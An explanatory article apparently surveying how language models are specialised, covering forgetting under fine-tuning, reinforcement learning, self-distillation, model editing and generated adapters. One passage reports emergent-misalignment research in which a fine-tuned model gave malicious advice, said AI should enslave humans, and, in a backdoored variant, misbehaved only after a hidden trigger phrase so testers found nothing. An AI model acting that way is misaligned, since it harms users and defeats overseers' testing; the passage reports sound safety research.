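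*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) tested whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. Among models that fitted the new task equally well, those trained with LoRA still forgot less than those trained with full fine-tuning. But at high learning rates, meaning large training steps, LoRA forgot more.

"LoRA Without Regret" qualified the earlier finding that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning. In experiments with Llama and Qwen models, LoRA learned as well on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that the adapters covered all layers and not only attention. It fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could store.

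For reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines explains this by counting information. If the model learns about one bit from each attempt at a problem, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has 3 million numbers, which is ample room for that information.

These experiments measured how well models learned, so they provide little evidence about forgetting. When the company tried LoRA on its staff assistant, the model learned less from the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found a substantial loss with plain LoRA. Its remedy, penalising changes to the weights that matter most for earlier abilities, recovered about 4 percentage points.

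LoRA therefore reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent it. Its more dependable benefit is that it leaves the original weights unchanged, so if the contract firm's adapter makes the model worse at email, the firm can switch the adapter off for email.

### Learning from the model's own answers

In on-policy training, a model learns from text it has just generated instead of from somebody else's examples. Reinforcement learning usually works this way, and it causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

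Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain the difference by how far training moves a model's behaviour. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

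Here $y$ runs over the possible answers. The result is zero if no probability has changed.

Suppose a model answering a contract question gives a 60% probability to one correct wording, 30% to another correct wording and 10% to a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning rewards either correct wording, so it might move the probabilities to 66%, 33% and 1%. If the firm's examples all use the second wording, supervised fine-tuning might move them to 1%, 98% and 1%. Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the divergence from the original model is about 0.14 for the first and 2.33 for the second, because the second has almost stopped using the first correct wording.

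To test the idea, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of training settings for each method. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Models trained with reinforcement learning improved at the new task with hardly any change in their earlier abilities, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost earlier abilities as they improved, most of all in mathematics.

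The researchers examined the cause in a toy experiment. A small network had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and could do so by naming any digit of the same parity. The researchers checked how well it still recognised pictures of clothes, which it had learned earlier. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

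The researchers calculated a set of labels that were correct but moved the network as little as possible. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is the best evidence that how far training moves the network matters more than the training method. A company can therefore reduce forgetting by choosing examples close to what its model would already write.

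The relationship is weaker in language models, where the divergence explained 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between divergence and lost ability was only moderate, at 0.52. In some of its comparisons, a model that had moved further did not forget more. *RL's Razor* does not explain why a larger shift on the new task should disrupt old knowledge, or establish whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

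The practical finding has held up better than the explanation. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (October 2026) compared models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The further-trained versions lost so little of their ability to follow instructions that the researchers saw no reason to apply their own remedy.

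Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach new facts, because it can only strengthen answers that the model already gives. It also requires a way to score answers, which many companies lack even when they have examples of good work.

### Using an earlier version as the teacher

On-policy distillation keeps the advantage of learning from the model's own answers without needing a grader. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model then reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. In the version that Thinking Machines uses, the score for token $x_t$ is

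$$\ln \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \ln \pi_{\text{student}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before that token. Training makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely. Reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole answer, while this method gives one for every token, so the student finds out where it went wrong.

To repair its staff assistant, Thinking Machines used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The assistant answered ordinary chat prompts unrelated to the company's documents and learned to answer them as the original model would have.

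| Version of Qwen3-8B | Questions about company documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

The repaired model recovered nearly all of its ability to follow instructions and did slightly better on the documents. The company suggests alternating the two steps, so that a model learns new material and then recovers its old behaviour. The result is encouraging, though it comes from one small model, a private test and a company that sells training. IFEval also measures only one of the abilities a model could lose.

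The method requires the teacher's token probabilities, which anyone can calculate from an open-weight model. A company that rents a closed model may not be able to get them.

### A model that teaches itself from examples

Self-distillation fine-tuning, which Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues introduced, makes on-policy training possible with nothing but examples of good work. It relies on the model's ability to learn from its prompt. The contract firm could apply it to its archive of approved reviews like this:

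1. The model reads a clause and writes a review. In this role it is the student.
2. A second copy, the teacher, reads the same clause together with the review that the firm approved. The prompt asks it to respond in its own way.
3. At each token of the student's review, the software compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to the next token.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring the student closer to the teacher.
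5. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, so the teacher changes too.

In symbols, with $x$ for the clause and $c$ for the approved review, the training reduces

$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

*Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) describes the teacher's output as a rewrite of the example that keeps its meaning but stays within what the model would naturally say. The student learns the substance of the lawyer's review without having to copy its style.

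Shenfeld and colleagues checked whether the model was fit to act as the teacher. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42% of the time alone and every time when it saw the relevant example. As teacher, it also behaved much more like the original model than a model did after ordinary fine-tuning, with a divergence of 0.68 against 1.26.

They then trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With self-distillation, the model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with supervised fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training moved on to the next. Olmo-3-7B-Think, also trained with self-distillation, reached 43.7% on the medical questions and kept most of its long reasoning.

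The method is limited by how well the model learns from context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points better with 7 billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion. This suggests that the two ways of adapting a model are less opposed than the debate implies, since a general model that learns well from examples in its context is also easier to specialise.

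Self-distillation takes about two and a half times the computation of supervised fine-tuning, and some forgetting remains. The student can also learn odd patterns, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when it has seen no text. Shenfeld and colleagues mostly avoid this by excluding the first few tokens of each answer from training.

### Where self-teaching fails

These habits may be a sign of a deeper problem. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related method, SDPO, in which the teacher sees feedback or a correct solution. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order, and compared SDPO with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that Agrawal and colleagues tested against prompt rewriting.

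SDPO learned faster at first. After the mathematics stage, it scored 56.4% on a set of competition problems, compared with 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% for the base model. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had dropped to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, below the base model's 48.9%. In a version where the teacher followed the student more quickly, scores fell almost to zero after the third stage. GRPO finished above the base model in every category.

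SDPO trains on the model's own answers and still causes forgetting, so on-policy data can't be enough to prevent it. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward lets the model succeed in whichever way requires the least change. A teacher that has seen one solution pushes the student toward that solution at every token, including its formatting and wording. If the teacher is then updated to match the student, the two reinforce each other's quirks.

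This is also a reason for caution about self-distillation fine-tuning, but it doesn't refute the earlier result, because the two methods give the teacher different material and train on different sequences. Keeping the teacher fixed between periodic updates made SDPO considerably more stable in mathematics.

Undoing part of the training also helped. After the mathematics stage, Wang and colleagues kept only the 16 strongest directions of change in each weight matrix and halved their size. The model kept most of its gain in mathematics, scoring 50.2%, while its score on a set of logic puzzles recovered from 74.5% to 79.4%, close to the original 81.6%. This takes very little compute because it needs no further training.

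### Changing only the weights that store a fact

Lin and colleagues address the cause of forgetting more directly, by storing new knowledge in weights that other abilities rarely use. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots. For each token, the model reads only a few dozen slots in each of four parts of the layer.

To learn a new fact, the software looks for slots that the fact uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. It scores slot $i$ with a formula that search engines apply to words:

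$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \ln \frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ counts how often the new text uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of comparison batches of ordinary text, and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. With 1,000 comparison batches, a slot used in all of them scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The training then changes only the slots with the highest scores (500 in the main experiment) and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

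The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and tested it on a separate set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and only 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, and with this last method the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other two.

That difference is striking, but the model was tiny by current standards and had the memory built in from pre-training, whereas companies usually start from models without one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing models and also reports minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning severely damaged the same models' mathematical reasoning. The evidence for the method mostly concerns facts, and it is unclear whether a few hundred memory slots could hold a skill such as negotiating a liability cap.

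### A hundred updates in a row

Most of these experiments involve one new task or a handful. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 100 tasks, each with 50 or 100 question-answer pairs, and the model could not return to earlier examples.

After plain fine-tuning on all 100 tasks in turn, the model could answer only 1.2% of the questions. The best single remedy raised this to 8.1%. A combination of four remedies reached 34.9%:

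- Before each task, the model generated imitation examples of earlier tasks and trained on them again.
- One penalty kept its predictions on the new questions close to those it would have made before.
- Another protected the weights that had mattered most for earlier tasks.
- After each task, the software merged the LoRA adapter into the main weights and started a new one.

Rehearsal and merging contributed most, and they worked far better together than apart. On questions from public quizzes and exams, using both gained 46.9 points, while their separate gains added up to 13.9.

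Zhang and colleagues also measured a half-life, the number of later tasks after which accuracy on a task had halved. Plain fine-tuning had a half-life of one or two tasks, and the four remedies together extended it to between 19 and 32. At one update per working day, even the longest half-life would be about six weeks, which is faster forgetting than an employer would accept from a new employee.

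Even that figure comes from an easy test, which reused the exact questions from training, and the model might have failed rephrased versions. Every method also substantially reduced the model's ability in general mathematics and knowledge. However, the ban on keeping old examples is stricter than most companies would face, and the study tested neither reinforcement learning nor self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the teacher sees an example of good work. GRPO's success over four domains is encouraging, but it does not show that the method would work over 100.

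### Damage that standard tests miss

A company that checks its tuned model on ordinary benchmarks may miss a loss of in-context learning. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analyses this loss in a simplified transformer that learns to predict a number from examples and can be solved exactly.

In one of their settings, the lowest possible error is 0.1, and a model that always guesses zero has an error of 1.1. Fine-tuning all the attention weights to do the task without examples lowers the error to 0.1. But this training destroys the mechanism that made examples useful, so the error rises toward 1.1 as the prompt fills with examples of the same task.

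Lee and colleagues therefore tried training only the weights that produce attention's values, without changing the queries and keys used to search the prompt. By their formulas, the error in the same setting is about 0.32 without examples and approaches 0.11 as the number of examples grows. The model gives up a little accuracy without examples but keeps its ability to learn from a prompt.

The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Ordinary fine-tuning on humanities questions improved the model's answers when the prompt contained no examples but worsened them when it did, while training only the value weights avoided the loss. Adding examples to the training prompts helped further in the humanities but hurt the model's use of examples in science subjects. Malu and colleagues had found that the choice of training examples can teach a model to ignore its prompt. Fine-tuning that weakens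 a model's use of examples is a second way to get a specialised model that disregards an updated playbook.

Training a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a small set of questions that the researchers selected, while the original model gave none.

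When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant it was supposed to be. In another version, a model trained to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase misbehaved only when the phrase appeared, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

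The methods that reduce ordinary forgetting don't rule out emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, and in models as small as half a billion weights. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found that reinforcement learning could cause it as well, and that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour, so the damage is often easy to repair once somebody notices it.

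A law firm's approved reviews are very different from these training sets, which were deliberately harmful. Still, the firm should test its tuned model on questions outside contract law before giving it to clients.

### What works, and at what scale

A company can now train a model for one job with little risk to the model's other abilities, as long as it keeps the original weights and the training data. When the contract firm's rules change, it can go back to the base model and train a new adapter on a corrected set of old and new examples. This avoids a chain of updates but requires a full training run each time.

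If software can check the answers, reinforcement learning is the best-supported choice for keeping old abilities. If the firm has only examples, self-distillation looks promising for models of 7 billion weights or more, but the firm should test the model after every stage. The repair step from Thinking Machines is worth adding if the model has to absorb a large body of documents.

The controlled experiments mostly used models with between 1 and 14 billion weights, far smaller than today's frontier models. Evidence from larger models comes mainly from developers' own practice. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-5, a large open-weight model, faced the same problem over successive stages of reinforcement learning and also used distillation to solve it. Unlike a law firm, they had a big team and full control of the training.

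None of this is yet the continual learning Patel wants, in which one model learns on the job for months. For now, forgetting is a stronger argument against a general model that keeps updating its own weights than against specialised models, because a specialised model has less to remember and its owner can always start again from the base model.

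## Writing particular facts and documents into a model

Training a new adapter is a slow way to correct one fact. If the contract firm raises its standard liability cap from twelve months' fees to eighteen, it might prefer to change only the weights that hold the old number. Model editing attempts this, and its developers report success rates close to 100%. Those rates fall by more than half when the model answers questions in ordinary use. Newer methods convert a whole document into trained numbers that the model loads instead of the text.

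### Where a model keeps a fact

Between its attention steps, a transformer passes each token through a feed-forward layer, which contains two weight matrices. Editing methods treat this layer as a store of facts. The first matrix produces a key, a list of numbers that identifies a subject such as the Space Needle. The second matrix, $W$, turns the key into a value, which carries what the model knows about that subject. (Attention has its own separate keys and values.)

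Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, investigated where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the subject's name, so that the model often failed to give the right answer. Then they restored one internal state at a time to see which brought "Seattle" back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward layers mattered much more than attention.

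### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

The same researchers built ROME (rank-one model editing) to test whether they could rewrite a fact at that location. To make the model believe that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It finds the key, $k_*$, by running the model on short random passages that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the results.
2. It searches for a value, $v_*$, that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it. A penalty keeps the model's idea of what the Space Needle is from changing.
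3. It replaces $W$ with a matrix that turns $k_*$ into $v_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the value that produces "Paris" and the one the layer gives now. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which features are common among keys. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ reduces the weight of the common features, so the edit responds mainly to the features that distinguish the Space Needle. The change is the product of one column and one row of numbers, like a rank-1 LoRA adapter, but ROME calculates it directly instead of training it.

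For any other key $k$, the layer's output shifts by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

For the Space Needle the fraction is 1, so the output moves all the way to the new value. If the fraction were 0.1 for Pike Place Market, its output would shift by a tenth as much, and the model would probably still place it in Seattle. But the small shifts add up over thousands of edits.

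### Thousands of facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts. Their version, MEMIT, stacks the new keys into a matrix $K_1$ and calculates one change for all of them:

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

$R$ holds the gaps between the values the new facts need and the values the layer gives now. $C_0$ stands for the keys already in the model, and a larger $C_0$ preserves old facts better but fits new ones less closely. MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new facts, whereas ROME forces each new fact to fit exactly. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J). It took 7.4 hours to make 10,000 edits. Fine-tuning took about 29 minutes, but the fine-tuned model could no longer write fluent text.

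MEMIT trades new facts against old ones, whereas AlphaEdit tries to avoid the trade. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, multiply the change by a projection matrix $P$, chosen so that $PK_0 = 0$, where $K_0$ contains the keys to preserve. Then

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the layer gives the same output as before for every preserved key, however large the edit. Suppose keys had only two numbers, and the second number was zero in every key worth preserving. The projection would make the edit respond only to the second number, so it could not affect any preserved key.

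Real keys have thousands of numbers and rarely leave any direction completely empty. AlphaEdit estimates $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and treats a direction as empty if the keys for those facts barely use it. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers other facts only to the extent that their keys resemble those in the sample.

All three methods score well on CounterFact, a set of false statements for a model to adopt. An edit counts as successful if the model now finds the new answer more probable than the old one. The last column shows how often the model still prefers the right answer about similar subjects, with its score before editing in brackets (all in per cent):

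| Method and model | Edits | New answer preferred | Preferred when rephrased | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 1 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 (78.1) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 (83.5) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 (89.5) |

The methods can't be ranked from these rows because the models and numbers of edits differ. On the same Llama model and edits as AlphaEdit, MEMIT scored 65.7, 64.7 and 51.6, so AlphaEdit's projection helped a great deal. AlphaEdit still damaged many facts about similar subjects, though its mathematics might seem to rule that out.

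### How the tests flattered the methods

A model can assign a higher probability to "Paris" than to "Seattle" and still give a bad answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited correct answers into models that had got questions wrong, then asked the questions again. When Llama-2-7b-chat had to write its own answers, six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% reported in earlier work. ROME reached 58.5%, slightly below the 61.1% achieved by a simple form of fine-tuning.

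Much of the difference came from teacher forcing. The answer to one question, whom the photographer Grete Stern married, was Horacio Coppola. If a model began its answer with "Peter", a test with teacher forcing would still supply "Horacio" before checking whether the model predicted "Coppola", so the model could get credit for the second name in an answer it would never have written.

The older tests also cut off each answer at the length of the correct one and ignored whatever the model wrote next. One edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated his name over and over. Another correctly answered "April 1st", then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. With Llama 3 8B, ROME's success rate fell from 78.3% to 55.6% when each answer ran until the model ended it.

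Yang and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion weights and did not include AlphaEdit. But their criticism applies to any editing method whose developers measure only the probability of a known answer.

### What an edit leaves unchanged

ROME edits a fact without updating the other facts that follow from it. For example, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris should also place it in France and mean that a visitor to Seattle can't climb it. Meng and colleagues explain that a model stores the link from the landmark to the city separately from the link back, so changing both takes two edits. MEMIT has the same limit. Researchers call the further changes that an edit should cause its ripple effects, and the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) lists a study of them among the field's three core papers.

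An edited model may also produce made-up consequences of the edit. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated the claim that he had invented the first vaccine. The edit had clearly affected more than one sentence, but nothing in it supported this claim.

For the contract firm, this could mean a model that correctly states the new eighteen-month cap but still accepts an offer of fifteen months, because it judges clauses by the old standard. The firm could list the consequences and edit each one into the model, but it would then have a set of training examples and might as well fine-tune. Putting the new cap in the prompt might avoid this work, since Lampinen and colleagues found that a model can often work out the implications of facts in its prompt.

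Editing is also narrower than fine-tuning in the kind of knowledge it can add. ROME and MEMIT store facts that link a subject to an object, such as a person to a job, but not procedures, such as how to negotiate a liability cap.

### Keeping a model working through many edits

Facts change at different times, so a company would need to edit the same model repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested repeated editing on GPT-J, one fact at a time. With both ROME and MEMIT, damage to neighbouring facts grew as edits accumulated and some earlier edits were lost, though MEMIT lost only about a third as many as ROME. In Yang and colleagues' more realistic test, simple fine-tuning still got 40.5% of answers right after 1,000 consecutive edits, while the other methods averaged 9.3%.

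AlphaEdit can make more edits before performance declines. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed its main results and found it stable up to 3,000 edits, but performance declined after about 5,000. Its advantage was uneven on newer model families. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and their refusals of unsafe requests. One likely reason is that the method calculates its protected space only once, from a fixed sample of facts, and that space has limited room for new ones.

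In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down sooner, after 2,000 edits. Batch size may explain the difference. Fang and colleagues made 100 edits at a time, so 2,000 edits required 20 changes to the weights, whereas Liu and colleagues made 2,000 separate changes.

They trace the collapse to the growth of the weights. If each edit ignores the ones before it, the size of the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits. Methods that take earlier edits into account slow this to logarithmic growth. Liu and colleagues stop it by keeping two running totals. For a new fact with key $k$ and gap $r$, measured against the original weights, the software updates

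$$A \leftarrow A + \lambda kk^{\top}, \qquad B \leftarrow B + \lambda rk^{\top}$$

and sets the total change to the original weights to $BA^{-1}$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight new facts get, and $A$ starts with a term that represents the old keys. Sums come out the same in any order, so 10,000 separate edits give the same result as one batch of 10,000. (This holds exactly only when edits to one layer don't alter the keys and gaps in the next.)

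With this method, Qwen3-8B went through 10,000 single edits with little loss of general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 72.5% after 1,000 edits and 70.5% after 10,000. On CounterFact, it gave the new answer to 91.3% of the original prompts but only 49.0% of rephrased ones, and it kept its original answer to 8.8% of unrelated questions. That last score had fallen to 11.3% after the first 1,000 edits, so most of the damage came early. Results were better on ZsRE, a set of ordinary factual questions, with 84.5% on rephrased prompts and 37.2% on unrelated ones. Liu and colleagues measure success by the probability of the target answer, so Yang and colleagues' objection still applies.

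Other methods from 2026 also get past the old limits:

- *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) examines two editors that remain stable over 20,000 edits, made in 200 steps. They depend on a normalisation step, and performance collapses at once without it.
- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, also reach 20,000 edits, by protecting the strongest directions in each weight matrix.
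- Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, change only a sparse set of components, and preserve general knowledge and mathematical ability after 3,000 edits.
- *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) concentrates on making edited facts hold up in new settings, and reports large gains over older methods at 5,000 edits.

Edited models still show problems on harder tests after a few dozen edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests whether an edited model can use its new facts while following instructions. The paper's own method scored 67.3% after 20 edits to Llama 3.1 8B and 59.2% after 40. Researchers have therefore made good progress on keeping edited models from breaking down, but much less on making the edited facts reliable in use.

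A company can also update facts without changing the model's weights. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, retrieve the relevant new fact, add it to the question, and lower the probability of the model's old answer as it writes. They report better results than existing lifelong editing methods on three benchmarks. The contract firm could update its liability cap even more simply by changing one line in the playbook, and anyone can check that change.

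### Compressing a document into a trained memory

The case for storing information in trained parameters is stronger when a model has to read the same long document thousands of times. As it reads, the model saves the attention keys and values for every token in a KV cache to avoid recalculating them. The cache grows with the text and takes up expensive memory on the chip.

*Cartridges* (2025) replaces a document's cache with a much smaller one, called a Cartridge, which is trained in advance. The training procedure, Self-Study, splits the document into sections and has the model generate conversations about each one. It then uses distillation to adjust the Cartridge, leaving the model's weights unchanged, until the model makes the same predictions with only the Cartridge as it does when it can read the section.

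The conversations are essential, because training a Cartridge only to predict the document's next token gave worse results than leaving the text in the prompt. With Self-Study, Cartridges matched the full text on difficult long-document tests while using 38.6 times less memory and handling 26.4 times as much work in the same time. At that ratio, a 400,000-token archive would take up about as much memory as 10,000 tokens of text in the prompt. On a test of translating a rare language from a grammar book, the method also let a model with a 128,000-token window use 484,000 tokens of material.

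Each document needs its own training run, so the method is worthwhile only if enough requests use the document. A law firm might make a Cartridge for a body of regulations that it consults every day, but probably not for a contract it will review once.

### Refining examples instead of shrinking them

Context Tuning also trains a KV cache, but to improve accuracy rather than to save memory. In *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026) start with the cache that a model creates when it reads a few worked examples. They adjust the cache so that the model gets each example right. On most tasks, they hide an example's part of the cache while the model works on that example, because otherwise the model could copy the answer.

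They compared this with leaving the examples in the prompt, training a LoRA adapter, and test-time training, which trains an adapter on prompts that contain the other examples. The table gives accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and on ARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, along with the training time per task:

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | Training time | ARC | Training time |
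|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 50.4% | none | 13.3% | none |
| LoRA | 51.7% | 9 s | 13.5% | 14 s |
| Test-time training | 57.8% | 14 s | 23.8% | 56 s |
| Context Tuning | 57.9% | 7 s | 23.8% | 26 s |
| Test-time training, then Context Tuning | 58.2% | 17 s | 25.8% | 63 s |

Context Tuning performed as well as test-time training in about half the time, without changing any weights. With larger models, it also outperformed placing examples in the prompt, raising Qwen3-32B's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 63.1% to 69.1%. These results suggest that some of the advantage of training comes from practising on the examples, whether the learned information is stored in the weights or the cache. However, the tuned cache is as long as the original, so it saves no memory when the model is in use.

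### Adapters that another network writes

Cartridges and Context Tuning both need a training run for each new document or task. A hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network, can avoid this. *Latent Merger* (2026) describes several that generate a LoRA adapter in a single pass. Text-to-LoRA starts from a task description, and *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) starts from a document.

For the contract firm's playbook, Doc-to-LoRA would work like this:

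1. The base model reads the playbook, and the software collects its internal states for all the tokens.
2. The hypernetwork compresses these states to a fixed size.
3. It turns the result into the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter for each layer it adapts. It processes a long document in chunks and combines them into an adapter of higher rank.
4. The base model loads the adapter and answers questions without the playbook in its prompt.

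The hypernetwork must first be trained on many documents to generate adapters that make a model answer as if the document were in its context. It can then generate an adapter for a new document without further training.

Until recently, researchers had shown this only on models with up to 14 billion weights. Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizer*, generated adapters for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. They used new documents of up to 4,096 tokens and gave the model only a three-word instruction. The model predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time with the adapter and 63.4% without it.

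This shows that the adapter stores much of the document's content, but not that it can replace the text. The baseline model had not seen the document, and Devine and colleagues say that adding the text alongside the adapter can raise accuracy further. They also used teacher forcing, which supplied the correct earlier tokens at each step. A model with 84.9% accuracy per token could still get a liability cap wrong, because one wrong token can change twelve months to eighteen.

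### Between a prompt and a specialised model

These methods combine features of in-context adaptation and fine-tuning. A Cartridge requires training, although it leaves the model's weights unchanged, as a prompt does. Generated adapters add weights, as fine-tuning often does, but a network produces each new one in a single pass.

Generated adapters also keep one of the main advantages of context. As *vSFT* (2026) points out, people can store and edit the information as ordinary text, then turn it into an adapter only when they need it. If the firm's cap rises to eighteen months, someone changes the playbook and the software generates a new adapter from scratch, so edits don't accumulate in the model. But lawyers can't read the adapter, so the firm would still have to test whether it follows the playbook.

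In other respects, both remain closer to fine-tuning. Like ordinary adapters, they work with only one base model. Devine and colleagues reduce this problem with a hypernetwork that needs only the thin layers at each end replaced to work with a different base model. Both methods also require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can use them only if the provider offers them.

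If generated adapters become reliable, the number of specialised models could rise greatly without much change in how companies adapt models. A provider might create an adapter for each customer's handbook and discard it at the end of the day, but customers would still steer one general model by writing documents.

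## When specialised and general models were compared

A specialised model is worth training only if it beats a well-prompted general model on accuracy, cost or speed. Companies have published comparisons of the two since 2023. Where later general models were given the same test, they usually outperformed the specialised model within about six months, and sometimes before its results were published. Cost advantages have lasted longer. In most cases, the company that trained the specialised model ran the comparison and chose the models to compare it with, and companies have little reason to publish comparisons that their fine-tuned models lost.

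### Early contests in finance, medicine and programming

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights. Bloomberg trained it from scratch on more than 700 billion tokens, about half of them financial text. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, outside researchers found that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before Bloomberg's announcement, did better than BloombergGPT on most of the tasks they compared. On one set of questions about company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was still better at picking out the names of companies and people. Because GPT-4 was a much stronger model in general, the comparison is little evidence of how much financial training adds to a given model.

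In May 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model fine-tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In November, Microsoft researchers reached 90.2% with GPT-4 and a prompting method called Medprompt. For each question, their software added similar questions from the training set to the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 had written for those examples. It then asked GPT-4 the question several times with the answer options shuffled and took the most common answer. This comparison was fairer than most because the general model also had labelled examples, supplied in its context. Microsoft sold access to GPT-4, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

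Fine-tuning did better in *LoRA Land* (2024), a paper from Predibase, which sold fine-tuning services. Predibase fine-tuned 10 small base models on each of 31 tasks, producing 310 adapters. On average, the tuned models scored about 10 points above GPT-4, which still did better mainly on broad tasks such as writing Python code. However, GPT-4 was given short prompts with at most one example, and Medprompt had already shown that more elaborate prompting could improve its results considerably.

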